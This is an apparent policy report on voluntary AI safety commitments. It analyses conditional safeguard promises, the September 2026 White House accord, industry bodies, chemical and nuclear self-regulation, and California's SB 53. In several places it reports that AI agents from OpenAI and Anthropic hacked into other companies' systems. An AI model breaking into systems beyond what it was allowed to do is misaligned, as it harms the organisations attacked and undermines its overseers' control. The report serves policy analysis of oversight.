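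Company A promises to have level 8 safeguards in place before it releases its model. If a rival releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards, A may drop below level 8, provided it announces this, keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's and adds little to the overall risk. Company B promises to move to level 8 once all its rivals have done so. A's promise resembles OpenAI's clause, and B's is a firmer version of Google DeepMind's passage.

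| Month | What happens | A's level | B's level | Why nobody has broken a promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | Both publish their promises | 5, with 8 planned | 5 | Neither has released a new model |
| March | B finishes first and releases its model | 5, with 8 planned | 5 | A isn't at level 8 yet, so B doesn't have to be |
| April | A confirms what B has done, announces an exception and releases its model | 6 | 5 | A is still above B and has told the public |
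| May | B reviews its position | 6 | 5 | A stopped at level 6, so B still doesn't have to move |

By May both models are on the market with weaker safeguards than either company's experts recommended. A's planned safeguards have fallen from level 8 to level 6, and B's have stayed at level 5. A can truthfully argue that its release added little risk, because anyone who wanted to misuse such a model could already use B's, and B can truthfully reply that no rival has reached level 8. An auditor with full access to both companies would find no breach.

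Now suppose that A finishes first. No rival has released a model with weaker safeguards, so A must release its own at level 8. B's only rival has then reached level 8, so B must do the same. Under the same wording, both companies now end up at level 8 because A finished first. B can avoid the stronger safeguards by rushing to release before A, which is the kind of race the safeguards are supposed to prevent.

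A third company can make things worse. If Company C makes no promises and releases a similar model at level 2, A may be able to drop to level 3 just by arguing that C's model has already created most of the danger. B never has to raise its safeguards while C stays at level 2.

With only two companies, A could solve the problem by giving up its exception. It would release its model at level 8 in April, and B would have to match it. With more companies, that isn't enough, because B is waiting for all of them. A minimum standard for everyone would work if someone enforced it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards, but it doesn't yet oblige any rival to do anything.

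B could also change its promise to require matching its most careful rival instead of waiting for every rival to reach level 8. In May it would then have to rise from 5 to 6. A may use its exception only while it stays above B, so A would have to move to 7, and B would have to follow. A would then go to 8, and B would match it. Both companies would reach the level their experts recommended, even though A had kept its exception.

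## The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of September 2026

At a White House lunch on 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed with President Trump on a one-page list of safety duties. The list's four points are the same for all six companies, and none depends on what a rival does.

Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai, Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman, Jensen Huang, Trump, and Elon Musk, whose company it calls SpaceXAI. Brockman, not Altman, signed for OpenAI. All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments, and all but xAI had signed the 2023 White House commitments.

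Trump published the document as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. He signed an order the same day telling government agencies to use it. So despite its title, the accord has little to do with the prohibition that the Future of Life Institute's signatories wanted.

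The companies and the president both had reasons to want an agreement that week. *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes growing pressure on the administration after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. The midterm elections were five weeks away. Amodei had also written 17 days earlier that the industry must slow down, but none of the agreement's four points deals with the pace of development.

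### The four points

The document is under 400 words long, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). News reports differ on how firm its commitments are. Reuters uses verbs like "urges" and "requests", while Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes what each company "must" do. The firmer reading fits the text better, since the signatories commit "each of our companies" to the controls and audits.

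| Point | What each company undertakes | What would suggest a breach | Who would know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Internal controls | Monitor its models during training and deployment, and ensure that they don't hack systems in unintended ways | A model breaks into someone's systems, or nobody is monitoring it | Perhaps the victim of a break-in, otherwise staff |
| 2. Internal team | Empower a team to ensure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | There is no team, or managers ignore it | Staff |
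| 3. Outside audit | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work as intended | There is no auditor, or the auditor isn't independent | The company and the auditor |
| 4. Board oversight | Appoint an independent committee of directors to receive reports from the teams and auditors | There is no committee, or executives sit on it | Directors, and shareholders if the company tells them |

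The first point covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies must monitor what their models can do and whether the models are misaligned. This is the only point with a result that people outside the company might see for themselves. For example, a bank might well notice if one of Meta's models broke into the bank's computer systems.

Meta would still have a defence. The duty is to have "robust internal controls" meant to prevent hacking, and Meta could say that its controls were robust but failed anyway. The four points don't specify how robust the controls have to be.

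How much the second point requires depends largely on the word "empower". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* mentions a New York Times report from the day of the signing, which alleged that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the models broke into Hugging Face in July. If that is true, OpenAI had people who saw the danger but didn't have enough power. The companies didn't specify whether they meant a team that can stop a training run, which would help with this, or one that can only write memos, which would not.

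A subtler weakness of the third point is that the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose Company A designs a system to review one in every hundred of its AI agents' sessions. If an auditor confirms that it does so and that staff follow up every alert, Company A passes, although 99% of the sessions go unreviewed. Company B intends to review every session, but its system is down a tenth of the time. It fails, although it reviews 90% of its sessions.

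Auditors in other fields usually treat the design of a control and its operation as separate questions. The accord clearly covers only operation. A conscientious auditor could also comment on the design, but a company that wanted to avoid that could hire one who would stick to the accord's wording.

The fourth point lets the auditor and the internal team take bad news to a board committee. Such a committee is a real forum in Bovens's terms, since directors can ultimately replace the executives who answer to them. How well this works will vary between companies. At Meta, Zuckerberg is chief executive and chair and controls most of the shareholder votes, so the committee's directors would owe their seats to the man they were overseeing. Anthropic's policy has its executives report to the full board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Neither is a board committee, so Anthropic may have to set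 one up or give an existing one the job.

None of the four points has a deadline, so a company could hire its first auditor in 2028 and say it had kept its word. The points also don't require a company to stop anything. If an audit found that xAI's controls weren't working, xAI would have to fix them but could keep training and releasing models in the meantime. The Seoul text at least includes a promise not to deploy a model in the extreme case.

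### Who picks the auditor

The companies apparently pick their own auditors. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) points out that they also don't have to publish what the auditors find. Zuckerberg told reporters that the auditors would report to company boards. The public may therefore never learn that an audit took place or what it found.

An auditor objects to this in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). The auditor argues that a credible audit market protects the public and also keeps auditors who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't".

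Suppose one firm offers a thorough audit that takes three months and might turn up something embarrassing, and another undercuts it with a two-week audit based mostly on interviews with managers. Both firms are independent and external, so either audit would satisfy the third point. If boards and customers can't tell the two audits apart, the thorough firm will lose business until it makes its own audits less thorough. Companies that want a good audit would then find it harder to buy one.

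Rules could fix much of this by specifying what an auditor must be allowed to see and how much of its income may come from one client. The companies could also pay into a common fund, as the Brennan Center proposed after the election accord. Unpaid evaluators such as METR avoid the problem, but there probably aren't enough of them to audit six large companies continuously.

### What "morally binding" adds

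A sincere promise is morally binding whether or not a president says so. The public mainly learns from the phrase "morally binding" that the accord isn't legally binding, and Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. *Newsweek Questions "Morally Binding" White House AI Accord* (2026) summarises a scathing Newsweek commentary that called morality perhaps the last word anyone associates with corporate boardrooms.

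The promise may still carry some weight, because the heads of six companies made it in front of cameras, and a company that broke it would look worse than one that had never promised anything. But somebody has to notice the breach and say so. Trump is the obvious candidate, as the only signatory who doesn't run one of the companies. He didn't sound likely to be strict, though. He praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and said it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", even though the document's third point requires companies to bring somebody in.

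Trump also said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misused AI. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has pursued several over broken promises about privacy. It might therefore act against a company that told its customers it had an independent auditor when it had none. But it would have to choose to bring the case, and a case over a vague word like "robust" would be much harder to bring.

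### Self-policing as praise and as complaint

Supporters and critics both describe the accord as self-policing. Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump meant "self-policing" as a compliment, and Vice President JD Vance welcomed the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

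The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a more measured defence. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but acknowledges that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Zuckerberg similarly told reporters that the agreement was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

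There is a good case for giving each company its own duties. A journalist can ask each of the six who its auditor is, and Nvidia can't reply that Google is handling it. The executives spoke in more collective terms than the commitment they had signed. Huang said developers were "moving together as one", and Amodei said "we all need to work together" to win safely. Neither remark would help anyone check whether Nvidia or Anthropic had kept its promise.

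Nvidia may have the easiest time explaining itself, because the accord is aimed at companies that train and deploy frontier models and Nvidia mainly makes chips. It could argue that the duties barely apply to it, much as Palantir did about the 2023 commitments.

Critics mainly complain that nobody outside the companies has any power over them. The Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, argues in *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that the only way to reduce the risks is through legal liability, regulation and "fundamentally changing the race dynamics" between developers.

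Pascal's point about the race is harder to answer. Hiring an auditor or appointing a board committee costs a large AI company very little and gives its rivals no real advantage, so each of the six could have promised to do these things without assurance that the others would follow. A joint accord is most useful for precautions that need every company to take part, such as delaying a dangerous model, but the four points include none of these. The joint format does make the companies easier to compare, and they also agreed to meet regularly about safety standards.

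Congress seems unlikely to provide the missing enforcement soon, though the accord leaves open the possibility that Congress will turn its terms into law. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who stood beside Trump and the executives that day, told reporters that advances in technology had made an earlier House report on AI legislation obsolete.

### What changed since 2023

The Joint Commitment is narrower than the White House commitments that most of these companies signed three years earlier. It is more specific about who inside a company has to do what, but it drops most of the earlier promises that the public could have checked.

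| Subject | 2023 commitments | September 2026 accord |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | Test every major new release, drawing on independent experts | Monitor models during training as well as deployment |
| Outside scrutiny | Independent experts take part in testing | An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls |
| People responsible | Empower trust and safety teams | Empower a team to check the controls, and appoint a board committee |
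| Public reporting | Publish a report on every significant new release | Not in the four points |
| Security of model weights | Limit access and watch for insider threats | Not in the four points |
| Outside reporting of flaws | Offer bounties or prizes | Not in the four points |
| AI-made audio and images | Add a watermark or record of origin | Not in the four points |

Including training is an improvement because a model can do damage before anyone releases it, and the 2023 companies had promised to test releases. The board committee is also new, and it resembles the overseers Thompson recommends.

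The loss of public reporting matters more than the other gaps. Wang and colleagues could score sixteen companies on the 2023 commitments only because the companies had published something. A researcher who tried to score the six companies on the 2026 accord might have no documents to read, even if all six had kept every promise. The omission of model weight security is also strange, since it was the companies' weakest area in Wang and colleagues' study.

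### The first ten weeks

By early December, about ten weeks had passed since the signing. That was plenty of time for the fourth point, since a board can appoint a committee in one meeting, but it may not have been enough to finish a first audit of systems this complicated. Good evidence of follow-through would be the name of an auditor, the name of the internal team's leader, or a list of the directors on the committee. The companies didn't promise to announce any of these.

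Shareholders may eventually learn more than the general public. Companies listed on American stock exchanges usually describe their board committees in documents they send investors each year, which should make the fourth point easier to check at Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia, and at Anthropic now that it has sold shares.

Anthropic and OpenAI have some arrangements that resemble what they promised, but these began before the companies signed and should not be counted among the accord's effects. METR's November review of Anthropic's risk report is close to the outside scrutiny described in the third point. But Anthropic had promised evaluators access before the accord, and the review was about the risk from automated research, not whether all the company's controls were working. OpenAI's board already had a committee on safety and security, so the company may have satisfied much of the fourth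 point on the day it signed.

The government has been creating its own bodies. At the White House, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members. Either body could become the forum that the accord lacks if it had the right to demand the audit reports and was willing to use that right.

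In a commentary published on 9 November, almost six weeks after the signing, the auditor was still asking for rules on how to do the audits. A company that wanted to keep its promise could have hired an auditor without waiting for those rules, but it would have had to decide for itself what to have audited.

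## Industry bodies that hold members to a shared standard

The White House accord let each company choose its own auditor and what the auditor would examine. An industry body could make both choices for all its members and check them again later. The AI industry has had a fairly weak body of its own since 2023, and three companies are planning another. Chemical makers and nuclear power companies have run theirs for decades, so there is some evidence on whether group promises work better when someone checks each member.

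### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in July 2023, the same month they promised the White House they would set up or join such a group. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), the executive director's testimony to Congress in June 2026, lists the same six members. Nvidia and xAI, which signed the White House accord, are not members.

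The Frontier Model Forum mostly writes guidance and pays for research. Its *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to July 2026. The Forum also manages a fund that has awarded more than $9 million in two rounds of grants, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). One grant helped fund a 322-question test on practical problems in virus research. Evaluators can use such a test on any company's model, so it makes sense for companies to share the cost.

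In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to tell each other about flaws in their models, attempts to steal or tamper with them, and dangerous new capabilities. The agreement, described in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, restricted the exchange to members. Eleven months later, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had "successfully shared" such information, including collections of jailbreaks. It gave no figures and didn't break the sharing down by company, so the public can't tell how much each member shares, if anything.

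The Frontier Model Forum requires members to publish guidelines for managing risks, show that their safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and support the Forum financially for at least three years, according to its *Membership* page. But the page doesn't explain how the Forum would check companies again after admitting them, or how it could penalise or expel them. The bylaws may allow expulsion, as trade associations' bylaws often do. The Forum's list of news and publications contains no finding against any member.

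The Forum would also be poorly placed to judge its own members. Its board has one representative from each member, so if someone accused OpenAI of breaking the rules, OpenAI and five other AI companies would hear the case. Members' fees fund the Forum, and its operating revenue was only $3 million in 2025, so it could hardly afford to lose a member.

The members also have not settled on a common way to let outsiders check them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that members "often differ" in what they want from outside assessments and how they approach them, and that few organisations can do rigorous ones.

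The Forum's members took the top six places when Wang and colleagues scored companies on the White House commitments. This is weak evidence that membership improves conduct, because the Forum admits only companies that already have a safety record.

Meserole told Congress that building on existing channels for sharing information would be "faster and more effective than standing up new institutions from scratch", but by September three of the Forum's six members were planning a new institution.

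### The planned standards authority

The plan grew out of Demis Hassabis's July 2026 proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which suggested that companies at first volunteer their most powerful models to a standards body for up to 30 days of review before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Amodei favoured a tougher option, a federal agency with the power from its first day to block a release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

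The companies first hoped for a government-backed body, and the Trump administration circulated a draft order to create one. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported in August that the effort had stalled. Meta seems to have played a part, since *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea.

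On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight, and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn gives a detailed account of that report in 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which lists four main tasks:

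1. support outside testing of models before release
2. write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
3. specify how companies should meet the voluntary promises they have already made
4. accredit independent auditors

Accreditation would address the auditor's complaint that careless firms could undercut careful ones. Specifying how companies should meet their existing commitments could matter even more. The Seoul commitments didn't appoint anyone to decide whether a public trial of Gemini 2.5 Pro counted as deployment, or whether xAI's draft counted as a published framework. A standards authority could decide such questions, at least for companies that accepted its rulings.

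In September, the working group still hadn't decided most of the important details, including how membership would work and whether the authority should run tests itself. Some of the planners thought the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests some models, lacked the resources to do enough. 李 also reports that the planners didn't expect to include Meta and many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, though the standards could later cover their models if those models became capable enough.

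By early December 2026, the companies had apparently not launched the planned authority or announced who would belong to it. Some of its first rules might come from OpenAI's 30 November proposals for shared safety standards.

### What the American brokerage regulator can do

The reported model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA writes and enforces rules, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses professionals and resolves disputes. Its members fund it, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it.

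The resemblance between FINRA and the planned AI authority is so far mostly a matter of who pays.

| | Frontier Model Forum | Planned AI authority | FINRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must companies join? | No | Undecided, but no law requires it | Yes, if they deal in securities with the public |
| Who sits on the board? | One person from each member | Undecided | More public governors than industry ones |
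| Who inspects members? | Nobody, as far as the public knows | Probably accredited auditors, perhaps its own staff | Its own examiners |
| What happens to a member that breaks the rules? | No published penalty | Not set out | A fine, suspension or expulsion |
| Who supervises the body? | Its members | No government body | The SEC |

Compulsory membership supports all the other powers. A broker that refuses to pay a fine can lose its membership, and without membership it can't legally do business with the public. An AI company that refused to pay could leave its industry body and keep operating.

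Suppose a company would earn an extra $500 million by breaking the authority's rules and releasing a model early, and that the authority would catch it 80% of the time. Considering money alone, a fine deters the company only if it exceeds $625 million ($500 million divided by 0.8). But if the company can leave, it will never pay a fine larger than the cost of leaving. If leaving would cost it $50 million in lost business and bad publicity, the authority can't effectively fine it more than that, whatever its rulebook allows. So a voluntary body needs to make membership valuable before it can impose fines large enough to deter violations.

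Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a FINRA member for decades, yet neither FINRA nor the SEC uncovered his fraud before it collapsed in 2008. FINRA said it had no authority over the investment advice business, where the fraud took place. An AI authority with power only over public releases might similarly miss problems with models that companies use only internally.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical makers everywhere. Four years later, the industry's main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Companies had to follow codes of practice on subjects such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. But they reported on their own progress, and the association wasn't known to have expelled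 any for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, reduced their pollution faster than non-members. US law requires factories to report their toxic chemical releases each year, so King and Lenox could study thousands of plants, owned by both members and non-members, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what was normal for its size and line of business. They found that members improved more slowly than non-members by this measure.

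The companies that joined the programme may have differed from the others to begin with. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to account for this. They predicted whether a company would join partly from the earlier characteristics of other companies in its industry, which should affect its decision to join but not directly affect its pollution. Using data from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

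Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so members' plants were about three and a half years behind where they would otherwise have been. The estimate depends on the assumption about other companies' characteristics, which nobody can fully test. But two studies using different methods found no sign that the programme was cutting members' pollution.

Membership in the safety programme may have made pollution worse by giving companies a good reputation they didn't have to earn, which eased the pressure to clean up. Lenox and Jennifer Nash found some support for this in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003). They compared four trade association programmes and found that heavier polluters were more likely to join when a programme had no explicit penalties.

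Responsible Care appears to have worked better at preventing accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that it reduced the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by about 69%. An explosion destroys a company's own property, injures its staff and makes the news, while slightly higher emissions may go unnoticed. The programme may have worked best where companies already had strong reasons to improve and mainly needed to learn how.

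If so, a similar AI body might be good at helping companies stop their agents from breaking into other people's systems, because such break-ins are embarrassing and hard to hide. It would probably do less about risks that members can run for years without anyone noticing, such as weak protection against insiders.

The trade association tightened the programme in 2005 by requiring members to have an outside auditor certify their management systems. The pollution study ends before this and the accident study ends that year, so neither can show whether certification helped. The effect is also hard to isolate because the requirement covered all members, leaving no uncertified members to compare them with over the same years. Researchers have to compare members with companies outside the association, which may differ in other ways.

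The certificate is also limited to a company's procedures. To certify a management system, an auditor checks that the company has procedures for setting goals, assigning responsibility and correcting mistakes. A plant can have all of these and still pollute more than its neighbour. The third point of the White House accord has the same limitation, since under it auditors check whether a company's controls work as the company intended.

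### Nuclear power's inspectors

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) also began with an accident, the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. By the end of that year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had created INPO to raise standards at all of them. Joseph Rees tells its story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title describes the companies' situation after the accident, when each knew that another disaster at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

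INPO inspects every plant about every two years. A team that includes experienced staff from other companies' plants spends about two weeks on site, watching operators work, interviewing them and examining records. The inspectors report their findings to the plant's managers and the company's chief executive, who have to respond with a plan. The next team checks whether the plant has carried it out. INPO also gives each plant an overall grade from 1 (best) to 5.

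INPO doesn't show the grades to the public, but Rees describes how it brings the chief executives together once a year and shows them how their plants compare. Executives who might have ignored a technical report found it painful to come last in front of people whose respect they wanted. The meeting is the forum that Bovens describes, with members who understand the subject and a fixed occasion for asking questions.

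Poor grades also raise a company's insurance premiums, because the mutual insurer that covers damage to the companies' plants takes the grades into account. The insurer also requires INPO membership. Under federal law, if an accident anywhere in the country causes more harm than the operator's own insurance covers, every reactor owner must contribute, currently up to well over $100 million per reactor. Each company therefore has a direct financial interest in how carefully the others run their plants.

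But peer pressure sometimes fails without a government behind it. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania repeatedly during the 1980s, and its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In March 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a harsh assessment of its management, and its two top executives left. Rees thinks INPO's influence depends heavily on the commission, because a company that defies its peers knows the commission may step in.

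American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began. They produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 88% in 2000, and unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from several per reactor each year to fewer than one. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement was due to INPO, because there are no non-member American plants to compare and the government tightened its own rules after the same accident. The evidence for INPO is therefore less rigorous than the evidence against early Responsible Care, though Rees's account of how INPO changed particular companies makes an effect plausible.

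### Capture, exclusion and competition law

Sceptics worry that the companies with the most to gain would run the new authority. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, collected fees from the companies whose debt they graded. Hassabis answers that the funding must be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry" to attract talented staff and pay for large-scale testing, as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

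Both concerns are reasonable. To address them, the council suggests that companies pay for shared testing equipment while funders outside the industry pay the people who decide what counts as safe. A public majority on the board would also help, though the council warns that public members' interests can shift over time. A larger problem is that companies currently decide what an evaluator may see, usually under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time, so even a fully independent evaluator can miss problems.

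Smaller rivals fear having to follow rules their competitors wrote. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. In a blog post quoted by The Straits Times, Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to letting a few companies write them and questions "whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere has its own interest here, because its safety framework came last in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues and it would find a strict standard harder to meet than most companies would.

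An industry can use a standards body to block a competing product. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited about 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The proposal lost by four votes. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a maker of plastic conduit to hold one of the steel companies liable. The voters had followed the association's rules, and the steel industry could point to real concerns about toxic fumes from burning plastic, which made the motive harder to prove.

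Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the most likely to suffer in this way. After releasing a model, they can't monitor how people use it or withdraw it, so a standard that required continuous monitoring of users would exclude them. A fairer standard would specify the required result, such as a limit on how much help a model may give with a biological weapon, and let each developer show how it meets that requirement. The most capable models may have no way to meet such a standard with open weights, but they would then be excluded because of the risk they pose rather than because their developers can't monitor users.

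Leaving these developers out also has a drawback. If Meta stays outside the authority and releases a model with weak safeguards, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may allow OpenAI to relax its safeguards in response. The authority would need a rule against this, or exceptions in members' own policies could undermine the shared standard.

Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to hold back a product may be breaking the law even if they mean well. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the three companies didn't need an exemption to work together on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Meserole had sounded less certain in June, when he asked Congress for clearer guidance on what security information companies may share. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would give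 companies a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

Lehane may well be right about shared tests and incident reports, which restrict nobody's sales. An agreement to delay the next generation of models is much riskier legally, and an exemption for exchanging information wouldn't obviously cover it. Unfortunately, delay is the measure that most needs a collective promise. Government supervision would help here as well. American courts have shielded some conduct of securities self-regulators from competition law because the SEC oversees it, and a purely private AI authority would not have that protection.

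### What AI has in common with chemicals and nuclear power

| | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One company's disaster hurts the rest | Yes | Yes, severely | Probably |
| Companies compete with each other | Yes | Very little in INPO's early decades | Intensely |
| Insurance depends on good conduct | Not through the programme | Yes | No comparable system |
| A regulator licenses each site or product | Partly | Yes | No licensing law in the US |
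| The technology changes slowly enough for occasional inspections | Mostly | Yes | No |

Frontier AI most resembles nuclear power in that it has few companies and they share a reputation. The heads of the leading developers are few enough to meet in one room, as they did at the White House, so an annual comparison of audit results would be easy to organise. It might also motivate them to improve, since they care a great deal about how their rivals see them.

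The largest difference is competition. In the 1980s most American electricity companies had a local monopoly, so one plant could teach another how to avoid a shutdown without losing customers. An AI company that shares a safety technique may reveal how it trains its models, and its competitors can benefit if it delays a release. Pressure from their insurer and regulator also left INPO's members little choice about staying. Large customers could put some of the same pressure on AI companies by refusing to buy from developers that lack the authority's approval. Banks and government departments would be well placed to start.

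Inspections would also have to be far more frequent. A reactor changes little in the two years between visits, whereas AI companies release several models a year and use others internally before anyone outside knows about them. An inspection body would need staff permanently inside each company, or at least continuous access to its records. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators permanent access, so this is possible, but a body with the Forum's $3 million a year couldn't do it for every developer.

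Copying INPO's secrecy would be risky. Confidential grades encourage staff to speak frankly, and in nuclear power a public regulator also inspects every plant. The law required factories to publish their emissions whether or not they had joined Responsible Care, and only that data allowed King and Lenox to show that the program was failing. If an AI authority kept its grades secret and no law required companies to report comparable figures, it could fail for ten years and no outsider could prove it.

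## Laws that bind each company to its own published framework

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require AI companies to write safety frameworks. The laws mostly let each company write its own rules instead of setting how safe a model has to be, and California can fine a company that breaks the rules it wrote. A company can leave an industry body, but it can't escape these laws without giving up its business in the places that passed them.

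### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Anthropic had endorsed the bill, saying it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other frontier developers already followed.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. This threshold is fixed, so a rival's progress can't take a model out of the definition, as it can under the Seoul text. Most duties apply only to large developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up could therefore train a model as powerful as OpenAI's and not have to publish a framework until its revenue grew.

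A large developer must publish a framework that covers, among other things, its risk thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks of models it uses only internally. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

Under SB 53, a company must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model. A rule like this would probably have settled the argument over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Google had called that release experimental, and giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can help evaluate it doesn't count as deployment under SB 53.

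Most importantly, California's SB 53 requires a company to comply with its own framework. Until 2026, a company that ignored its framework risked little more than bad publicity in the state, but now it breaks the law. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a company's models, how it manages that risk, or whether it is following its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exemption doesn't extend to the duty to comply, so a company that sincerely misreads its own framework can still be in breach.

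Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, the limit is 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports go to officials, not the public.

Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. A single penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties, and a far smaller share for OpenAI.

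Suppose Companies A and B each test a new model for two weeks and then release it. Company A's framework promises four weeks of testing, while Company B's promises "appropriate" testing. Only Company A has broken the law, although both models are equally well tested. Before the release, Company A could have avoided the violation by reducing its promise to two weeks and publishing the change with a justification.

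### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a trade news site, reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the state has opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. As in California, these developers will have to publish frameworks, but they will have 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

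Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits could fill the biggest gap in SB 53, which leaves California's Attorney General to rely on company reports, whistleblowers and watchdogs to learn of a breach. But if auditors measure each company only against its own framework, those with undemanding frameworks will still find it easy to pass.

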